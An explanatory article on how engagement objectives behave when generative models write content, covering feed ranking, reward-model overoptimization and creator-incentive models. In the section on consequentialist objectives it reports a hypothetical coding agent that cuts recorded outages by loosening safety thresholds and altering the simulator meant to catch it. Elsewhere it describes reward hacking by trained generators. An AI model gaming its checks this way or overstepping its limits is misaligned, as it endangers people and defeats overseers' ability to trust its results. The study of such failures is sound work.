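# Engagement objectives when AI generates the content instead of selecting it

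## Engagement objectives, from ranking a catalog to generating the item

Engagement means the user reactions that an online service can measure, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Social feeds, advertising systems and many chat products adjust what they show people to increase it. Because engagement is easy to count, their designers use it as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers want, which here is something like "people find this worth their time".

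Until recently, a recommender (the program that decides what each user sees) could only choose from a catalog, the finite stock of posts, videos and ads that people had made. Generative models produce text, images and video on request, so a system that used to look for the headline most likely to attract a click can now write one. People disagree about how much this matters when the objective is misspecified, meaning that maximizing it leads to outcomes the designers or users don't want.

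### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so its ranking method is unusually easy to follow. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code, the system begins by gathering candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a model finds them by comparing a numerical summary of the user with numerical summaries of posts. A second model then estimates, for every candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. Finally the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

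score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system selects the candidates with the highest scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walkthrough of the code, the version that X published in August 2026 starts with a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

The weights show what the feed is tuned for. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main ones from the August release: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. In an example with invented probabilities, the model compares a friend's holiday photograph with a stranger's angry post about politics. The user has a 20% chance of liking the photograph and a 1% chance each of replying to it and reposting it. For the angry post, the chances are 4% for a like,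 8% for a reply, 3% for a repost and 0.05% for a report.

Photograph: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.16

Angry post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.08 + 1 × 0.03 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.333

The angry post scores twice as high, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. If the chance of a report tripled to 0.15%, the angry post's score would drop to 0.099, and it would rank below the photograph. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out. Reports are rare, so their small probability needs a large weight to affect the score. The sum is then adjusted. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from strangers keep 75%.

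X chooses these weights and can change them. According to a reading of the code by the commentator Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The overall design is much more stable. When Twitter first released its code and weights in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that it was a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Narayanan was glad that the formula seemed to leave out dwelling, the time a user pauses over a post, because rewarding it favors trashy material that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 code, however, gives each predicted second of viewing a small positive weight.

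### Why engagement and value come apart

A reply can express delight or fury, and the score counts both the same. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the posts in their "For You" feed and in their feed of accounts they follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values. Users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, according to Stanford HAI's account of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Stated values are also a proxy, since a person may have good reasons to read things that offend them. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher on the study, does not recommend feeds that contain only agreeable posts.

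These problems can arise even when a platform cares only about its users' welfare. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, presents a mathematical model of such a platform. The paper starts with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host infers that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

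In the model, each user combines an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and whose preferences count as the user's real ones. Items arrive one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and the time spent on the item would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q; otherwise it is done and gains nothing from any later item. Each item also has probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

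A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net gain of v − W on each. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items and costs W each time. Adding the two parts gives

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected net value is negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away, so both quantities are zero. The platform can observe only the session length. The table applies the formulas to four imaginary feeds, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

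| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Same interest, more moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

The two middle feeds produce sessions of equal length, but one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. An A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions of a live product, would rate them the same if it counted only items per session. A platform that maximizes session length will settle on the last feed, where the user gains nothing. Pushing any further makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary moreishness alone, the version with the most engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

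Maximizing engagement can also diverge from maximizing welfare when no craving is involved. Someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one good video, but a string of mediocre ones keeps them watching longer. If no available item is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, however, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

This model is theoretical and includes no measurements of actual feeds. It may also understate the harm to users, because it assumes they know how impulsive they are and stay away when a visit is not worth it, so on average they can never do worse than zero. Real people who misjudge their own self-control could. The model does show that the harm from an engagement objective depends on the range of content available to the optimizer. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast supply of posts to a party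 host who can bioengineer chips with great precision. The comparison is more literal for a generator, which can make content to fit the objective, than for a ranking system, which selects from existing posts.

### Four arrangements

The term "generative" causes confusion because it now describes systems that differ greatly in what they can show a user. The oldest arrangement is ranking existing items, as X does. The catalog changes by the minute as people post, but the ranking model adds nothing to it.

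Another arrangement, which engineers often call generative recommendation, still selects from a catalog. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Conventional recommenders pass candidates through a series of filters, each keeping the best of what the previous one let through, so an early mistake limits everything after it. OneRec replaces the series with one model. Each video is first given an identifier, a short string of codes that starts with a broad cluster of similar videos and then narrows it down. The model reads the identifiers of videos the user has watched or liked and writes new ones code by code, much as a language model writes words, until it has listed perhaps five to ten videos. Each new identifier is meant to point to a video that somebody has already made. In live use,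 the system raised watch time by 1.6% by searching the existing catalog better.

A language model asked for recommendations in ordinary prose can accidentally suggest items that aren't in the catalog. Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*, give the example of a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that appears in no database, which would be an error in a travel service. In the third arrangement, the system makes new items on purpose, for one user or for a group. Kuaishou's Recommendation-as-Generation system does this, as does the model presented in *Beyond Quality* (2025), which uses the content of an advertisement to write a set of headlines that are then shown to live users. The advertised product may be fixed, but the headline isn't selected from an existing catalog. However, the advertiser can read a finished batch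 of headlines before anyone else sees them, and in that sense the batch works as a small catalog.

Conversation, the fourth arrangement, usually lacks even a list of replies to inspect beforehand, because a chatbot composes each reply in response to what the user has just typed. AI companions, the chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, work this way. Mixed cases are common. A shopping assistant may be restricted to products in stock but write every sentence about them from scratch. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that such sentences can steer people toward items they would otherwise ignore, including high-margin ones. It helps to ask separately whether each thing the user sees comes from a catalog, since in this case only the products do.

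### Training a generator on clicks

A ranking system can sort its candidates by score. A generator has too many possible outputs to test them all on people. Engineers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of several outputs people will click on or prefer, and use its scores in place of people's reactions. Kuaishou needed a reward model even with a catalog, because a platform shows a user one list of videos per request and cannot observe how the user would have reacted to a different list. Deng and colleagues had the reward model score several lists for the same user, then trained OneRec on the best and the worst.

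*LOLA* (2024), for example, used data from 17,618 headline tests. Readers saw the 77,245 headlines 277 million times and clicked 3.7 million times, for an average click-through rate (clicks divided by views) of about 1.3%. The paper trained a language model to predict a headline's click-through rate and used the predictions to run headline tests more efficiently. Now suppose a publisher connects a predictor like this to a model that writes headlines.

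The simplest way to combine a generator with a reward model is best-of-n. The generator writes, say, 16 headlines for an article, the reward model scores them, and the publisher uses the one with the highest score, such as a 2.4% draft when most score around 1.3%. This method doesn't change the generator, and it can only choose among the 16 drafts.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the generator. The model writes headlines, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator so that whatever scored highly becomes more likely next time. After many rounds its ordinary first draft may look like the old winner, and the next winner may be something that the original model would almost never have written. To limit the drift, developers commonly subtract a penalty. The headline writer in *Beyond Quality*, which trains on a composite reward, maximizes

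average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from their original distribution, and β sets the price of moving.

The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes, and an optimizer tends to find them. Raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the intended goal, or that damage it, is called reward hacking. *Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case that predates today's chatbots. They trained a scorer to recognize sensational headlines, using online headlines with many comments as the positive examples, and then trained a generator by RL to raise the score. Maximizing the score alone produced unnatural phrases that the scorer rated highly but that were not sensational headlines. Balancing the reward against ordinary training on example text fixed this, and human judges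 then found 60.8% of the outputs sensational.

Whether that counts as a success depends on who is judging it. In the publisher example, the garbled phrases come from a gap between predicted and actual clicks, which live traffic exposes quickly because readers don't click on gibberish. A fluent, sensational headline over a dull article comes from a different gap, between what readers click on and what they are glad to have read. More traffic doesn't expose this gap, because every click is counted as a success. Improving the reward model closes the first gap but doesn't narrow the second. It may even make matters worse, because a less clumsy system can pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

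### The disagreement over generation

A common mistake is to reward engagement when the objective should reward value. Does this mistake do more harm when the system can generate the item than when it can only select one from a catalog?

One view is that generating content makes a flawed engagement objective a bigger problem, because a catalog limits how far a system can optimize a flawed score, while a generator can go past that limit and tailor the result to each person. A second view is that the catalog never imposed much of a limit, since it was already enormous and the people who filled it were already writing to rank well. A third view is that generation makes better objectives possible, because a system that can read and write language can take account of what people say they want and produce it. Older systems had to guess from clicks and could only offer what was already in the catalog.

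## The case that generation makes a wrong objective do more damage

If an engagement score overrates outrage, a ranking system can only favor the most outrageous posts already in its catalog, while a generator can write new posts that are more outrageous.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has made this argument about video, in remarks quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. Karpathy says TikTok gets people to make videos and then uses an algorithm to decide which one to show to whom. He calls this combination "a very, very poor optimizer", even though it already hooks people. When a neural network such as Google's Veo 3 generates the videos, engineers can calculate how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect a score, then adjust all of them together to raise it. This method is called gradient descent, and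 the score could be watch time, purchases after an ad or even the dilation of viewers' pupils. Karpathy adds that retraining may not be necessary, since repeatedly rewriting the prompts and keeping whatever works might be a strong enough optimizer.

One difficulty in training a generator for engagement is that engineers can calculate how a change to the network alters its output, but not how viewers will respond. To estimate that response, they need either a reward model or many live trials. Much of the technical evidence concerns what happens when training pushes a generator toward outputs that a reward model overrates.

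The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, goes further than Karpathy. It predicts that AI video could raise young people's viewing from about 3 hours a day to 12, and that a neural network built for the purpose could make something 10 or 100 times as addictive as anything a person could. Neither prediction is based on measurements.

Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), who work at Pinterest, make a milder version of this argument in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, a review of what can go wrong when generative models become part of a recommender. They list the "unrestricted input and output space" of these models among the reasons why they can worsen existing harms and create new ones, even when nobody intends harm. Their main concerns are stereotyping and poor service for some groups of users, so their review supports the general point about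 missing limits but does not address engagement.

### A worked example

Let x be the engagement that an item gets from a user, and suppose that the item's value to the user is

value = x − x²/4

| Engagement (x) | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.25 |

At low levels, engagement (x) mostly reflects real interest, so value rises with it. Beyond x = 2, whatever holds the user's attention does them more harm than good, but the system's objective counts only x.

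Suppose that the most engaging item in the catalog has x = 2. The system selects it, and the user gets a value of 1, the highest possible. The objective is wrong, but it does no harm because the catalog has no item with a higher x. If a generator with the same objective can reach x = 5, engagement rises by 150% and value falls from 1 to −1.25. The user would have been better off with nothing, but a team that watched only engagement would have seen progress throughout.

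The example also shows how a wrong objective can pass a test on the catalog. Every item there lies between 0 and 2, and in that range more engagement always means more value. An analyst who checked the proxy against careful surveys would find that it ranked the items perfectly, because the catalog has no items above 2, where value starts to decline.

The result depends on where the catalog ends. If the catalog stopped at x = 1, a generator that reached 2 would make users better off. If people who write for clicks had already filled it with items at x = 4, users would be getting nothing from the system even without a generator. The argument therefore holds only if the generator goes further than the catalog did and value falls in the region it enters. Value may not fall there even if the proxy is quite inaccurate.

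### When more search still helps

Suppose the proxy score is an item's true value plus a random error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system scores n items and shows the one with the highest score. Because value and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is true value and half is error.

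| Items to choose from | Proxy score of the winner | True value of the winner | Value if the system could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The top-scoring item is worth less on average than its score, and the shortfall grows with the size of the search. But the user still gains more from a system that can search further, even though its objective is half noise. The top-scoring item out of a million is worth 3.4 on average, compared with 2.3 for the top-scoring item out of a thousand.

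Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For normally distributed values and errors, the share of a high score that is real equals

variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the variance of the error is three times that of value, a quarter of each gain in the proxy is still real. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only thing wrong with a proxy, the true reward would always rise along with it. There would be no reason to fear a generator if the engagement measure had only this kind of error.

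### Errors with heavy tails

However, it matters a great deal whether the error has a light or heavy tail. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are thousands of times richer than average. More exactly, a distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

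Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when the error in a proxy has a heavy tail. With bell-shaped errors, an item with a very high score probably has both high value and a lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, the likeliest explanation for a very high score is one enormous error, which carries no information about the item's value. They prove that if the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then

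average value, given that value + error ≥ t → average value of all items

as the threshold t increases. A sufficiently demanding search ends up choosing items that are no better than random ones. If the tail of the error is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected items instead grows without limit.

They checked this with a best-of-n simulation, in which n ran from 1 to 65,536. Value had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the errors had a standard deviation of 1, so ordinary differences in score came mainly from value. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as n grew. They also tried heavy-tailed errors, using a lognormal distribution and two versions of the Student t-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter ends. In five of the six combinations, value rose at first and began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates.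 In the sixth, it peaked much later. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, the search never achieved much.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome. The user ends up with an average item and so loses all the benefit of the search, but the theorems don't show that the user is worse off than before it. The negative value in the worked example must come from something other than these theorems.

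A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, can fail when scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that a generator can then reach any average score, however high, while keeping its KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

Suppose errors have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an output's error exceeding x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If training makes them occur in 1% of outputs, the average score rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats (its usual unit). If training instead makes errors above a million occur in one output per 100,000, the average again rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Under a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees very little about the damage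 unless the error distribution has a light tail.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. Most of the results roughly followed a bell curve, and the one ambiguous case was consistent with a light tail. To see the failure in a real training run, they had to add a heavy tail themselves, by giving a small language model a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the model's text was still reasonable but used "the" a little too often. By the end, it was writing "the" over and over, and its proxy reward had passed a billion.

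So catastrophic Goodhart is possible, but the evidence from these two reward models suggests that it isn't the usual problem. However, both models score chatbot answers, and models that predict clicks or watch time might have errors that are distributed differently.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues found that more optimization against a reward model does not keep helping, although it should if the model's errors have light tails and are independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of value, because the outputs that a reward model overrates most may have features that make them worse.

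In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments on models of the GPT-3 generation. To avoid the expense of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to measure true quality. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose, leveled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

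They described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β × d)

RL: gold score = d(α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the effect that eventually reverses it. Both come from fitting the data, separately for each method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of candidates:

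KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 1.8 nats for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The proxy learns to reward length, and optimization eventually produces answers far longer than any it was trained on, at which point extra length no longer helps. The bell-curve example didn't have this problem because its errors were equally likely to be high or low however far the search went. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline gentler.

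The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the worked example. With α = 1 and β = 1/4, it becomes d − d²/4, which peaks at d = 2 and falls to −1.25 at d = 5. If we take the example literally, the peak corresponds to 4 nats, or the best of about 150 drafts, and d = 5 corresponds to 25 nats, or the best of about 200 billion drafts. Writing that many drafts of a headline is impractical, so best-of-n has its own practical limit.

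RL has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the model that the previous round produced. In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Per nat of KL divergence, RL improved the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did, and also degraded it more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 1/4, the gold score peaks at about d = 20 under the RL formula, compared with d = 2 under the best-of-n formula. The fitted coefficients differ between methods, so this compares only the shapes of the curves. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and RL reached a slightly higher peak. RL is therefore no more harmful than best-of-n at the same KL divergence or proxy score, but it is dangerous because it can keep moving a generator away from its starting point if nobody stops it.

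Two other results complicate the claim that more powerful generators are more dangerous. A generator with 6 billion parameters showed about the same gap between proxy and gold scores as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

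### How much data supports how much optimization

The 2022 curves left open how the safe distance depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published an answer in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

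√(the smaller of log M and K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. When K is small, the generator can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. When K is larger than about log M, moving further doesn't reliably help and risks overoptimization. The allowance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 nats, and doubling n in best-of-n uses about the same amount. By this rule of thumb, twice as much data justifies choosing among twice as many drafts.

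The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues increased the training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and found the highest gold score each reward model achieved at any n up to 8,192. The square-root formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, including when a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The experiments selected and reweighted existing answers without training a generator, and they didn't use human judges.

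The point where optimization turns harmful in the older curves moves as the reward model learns more, so it is not a fixed property of generators. It moves slowly, though. In the theory's simplest case, 500 times as much data raises the upper limit on improvement by only 37%.

M counts only comparisons that reveal what the designer wants. If the aim is for users to be glad of the time they spent, a large platform's billions of recorded clicks don't count, because they only measure what users click on. The relevant data may be a few thousand survey answers, which support a much shorter distance than billions of comparisons would.

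The gold model in the 2022 experiments has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues note that their curves omit any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. In an engagement product, the gold score corresponds to real clicks and the proxy score to predicted clicks, so the curves can't show whether readers fare worse while real clicks are still rising.

### Features that the objective leaves out

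Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model that case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People in the model care about several features of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so more of one can mean less of another.

Their example is a content feed with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers optimize only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, with starting numbers chosen for illustration.

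| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | What the system optimizes | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, a small loss of wellbeing allows a large increase in revenue, and everyone is better off on balance. Midway, the gain and the loss are equal. After that, each further increase in revenue does more harm than good, but the system continues because the losses don't appear in its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall whichever two features they put into the objective. Unlike the proxy in the bell-curve example, this one measures two good things without any noise, but it still leads to a bad result.

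In the table, diversity and wellbeing can't go below zero, which limits the loss. The paper's main theorem covers a harsher case, in which the omitted features can keep getting worse and each decline frees resources for the measured ones. If pushing any feature far enough eventually loses more utility than it gains, and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, total utility will drop below any level you choose, whatever optimization method the system uses.

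The damage depends on the trade-off between the features the proxy measures and those it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the system can hold the omitted features constant, improving a suitably chosen proxy is a real improvement. A generator that makes explanations clearer may raise engagement without harming the user's sleep or friendships, but one that learns to end every reply on a cliffhanger probably can't.

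The theorem's example is a feed that ranks existing content, but the theorem also applies to generators, so it doesn't prove that generators are worse. But a generator may have more ways to trade wellbeing for watch time. A ranking system can do this only with items that happen to raise watch time while lowering wellbeing, and a catalog may contain few extreme ones. A generator can search directly for content that has this effect.

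Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take this reasoning to its extreme in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a highly capable AI system with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, where the harm comes from the system's competence at the wrong task. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and is supposed to reduce outages. An agent acting at random would do little harm because it would struggle to get any change accepted. A very capable one could cut recorded outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that was meant to catch the problem.

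They also prove a result that resembles the case for a catalog. Let the system maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from a safe starting policy

where λ sets the optimization pressure. Under fairly mild conditions, even a proxy that carries very little information about what people want can improve on the starting policy if λ is suitably small. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. A catalog that ends at x = 2 in the worked example has the same effect as a well-chosen λ, except that nobody chose it. When a company replaces the catalog with a generator, it has to set the limit itself, and the theorem shows only that a good setting exists, without giving a way to find it. The catastrophes in the paper also require a far more capable system than a video feed, and the main proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others, apart from groups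 of outcomes that are equally good.

### Feedback that arrives too late

Even when value starts to fall, the loss can be small if someone notices and changes the objective. Suppose that value follows the earlier curve, which peaks at an engagement of x = 2, and that a platform learns how its users are faring after a delay of four weeks. If engagement rises by 0.1 a week, it will have reached 2.4 by the time the platform learns about the peak, and value will have fallen from 1 to 0.96. If a generator raises engagement by 0.75 a week, the same delay takes engagement to 5 and value to −1.25.

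Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. Suppose people regularly review the system and each time set it to optimize the features that matter most at that moment. Users are then guaranteed to benefit until those features matter no more than the omitted ones, provided that the system lowers an omitted feature only to raise a measured one and doesn't change things too much between reviews. A catalog helps to limit change between reviews because creators need time to discover what works and make more of it. A generator can shorten that delay to the length of a training run.

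Regular retraining helps only if it brings in the right information. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of collecting fresh human feedback and training a new reward model several times along the way. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

compared with training in one go. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Fresh feedback corrects errors that appear as the generator moves into unfamiliar territory, but if the feedback consists of clicks, it still won't reveal regret.

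Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They suggest learning people's preferences continuously while the system runs. This is difficult for an engagement product because the useful evidence arrives slowly. Clicks arrive within seconds, while lost sleep or a canceled subscription may take months to show up, and by then the platform may have retrained its generator dozens of times.

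## The case that the catalog was never much of a brake

In the worked example, the catalog protected users because it stopped at x = 2. Skeptics can reply that real catalogs passed that point years ago, because people who earn a living from views already make whatever the ranking rewards. If so, millions of people have spent years working out what engages viewers, and a generator may not find much that they missed. The number of hours viewers have in a day also limits how much engagement can grow.

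### Creators already follow the ranking

In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned that a change to Facebook's main feed was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, the same change led to more negative political messaging. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, cite this episode as an example of people tailoring content to an algorithm. Facebook got different posts without a generator, because people changed what they wrote to suit the new ranking.

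The size of the catalog matters too. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a year of data from one channel of a Chinese video platform, which alone supplied about 118 million videos. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best of a million items had a proxy score of 6.9, and the best of a billion would score about 8.6. So if a generator only adds more items of the kind people already make, having a thousand times as many candidates raises the top score by about a quarter. This calculation fails if scores have a heavy tail, or if training has moved the generator away from anything people would write.

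Attention is another limit. A platform can add as many videos as it likes, but viewers don't get more time to watch them, so a new video takes most of its views from other videos.

### Competition between quality and tricks

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models what this competition does to a catalog. Two or more creators each make one item and decide how much quality to put into it, which is expensive, and how many gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline, which are cheap. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike tricks, and they refuse any item whose value to them is below zero. The platform shows each user the most engaging item they would accept. A creator whose item reaches every user earns 1, and creators pay their production costs whether or not anyone sees the item.

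In the simplest version of the model,

engagement = quality + tricks

value to the user = quality − tricks/t + α

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality. The table shows some items a creator might make when t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1.

| Item | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user | Cost to the creator |
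|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tricks and some quality | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.65 |
| The most a creator can afford | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.64 | 0 | 1 |

The first unit of tricks uses up all the value the user would have had. After that, a creator who wants more engagement must also add quality, but only enough to keep the user from leaving. In equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing strategy alone, creators choose at random how much of both to add. With two creators, the user's average value is about 0.003. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would make no effort, and the user would get a value of 1.

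Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are all alike and effortless content has some value, ranking by engagement always leaves users worse off than random recommendations. With two types of user, either method can be better for users. The model matters to skeptics because its human creators already leave users with almost no benefit, so a generator with the same objective could do little further harm.

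Generative tools presumably make tricks even easier to produce, which surprisingly raises quality in the model. With two creators and the values above, the average quality of what the user consumes is 0.14 if γ = 0.5, 0.52 if γ = 0.1 and 0.67 if tricks take no effort. When tricks take less effort, creators can put more into quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a ranking formula, as X does, might improve quality by making the formula easier to game. But the user in this example doesn't benefit, because tricks increase along with quality and cancel the gain.

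The model predicts that quality and tricks will tend to appear together. Immorlica and colleagues checked this with a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated the top ten tweets in their ranked and chronological feeds. They used a tweet's likes to measure quality and the reader's rating of the author's anger to measure tricks. The correlation between the two measures was 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This result is weak support for the prediction, since likes are a form of engagement and angry tweets may attract more of them whatever their quality.

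The conclusion that a generator can't take any more from users also assumes that they know what an item is worth to them and leave when its value is negative. That may be too optimistic, as the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues suggests.

Differences between users also matter. Suppose some users tolerate tricks twice as well as others, so that t = 2 for them. An item with one unit of tricks and no quality is worth 0 to the less tolerant users but 0.5 to the more tolerant ones. If creators have made nothing more extreme, the tolerant users still get 0.5. A generator could write them a version with two units of tricks, which would double engagement and reduce the item's value to them to 0. A catalog could therefore still protect users whose weaknesses no creator has found worth targeting.

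### Crowded topics and neglected users

Hron and colleagues come closer to describing a catalog without limits. Most earlier models limited creators to a fixed list of possible items, but in theirs, which they call an exposure game, a creator can make any item the recommender can represent.

The recommender calculates how well a user and an item match by multiplying their numerical summaries entry by entry and adding up the results. The probability that a user sees item i is

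exp(match with i / τ) ÷ Σ exp(match with each item / τ)

where τ (tau) controls how much the system explores, meaning how often it shows items other than the best match. If a user has a match of 0.9 with one item and 0.5 with another, the first gets 98% of the exposure when τ = 0.1 but only 60% when τ = 1. Creators understand all this and design their items to win as much as they can of a fixed pool of attention.

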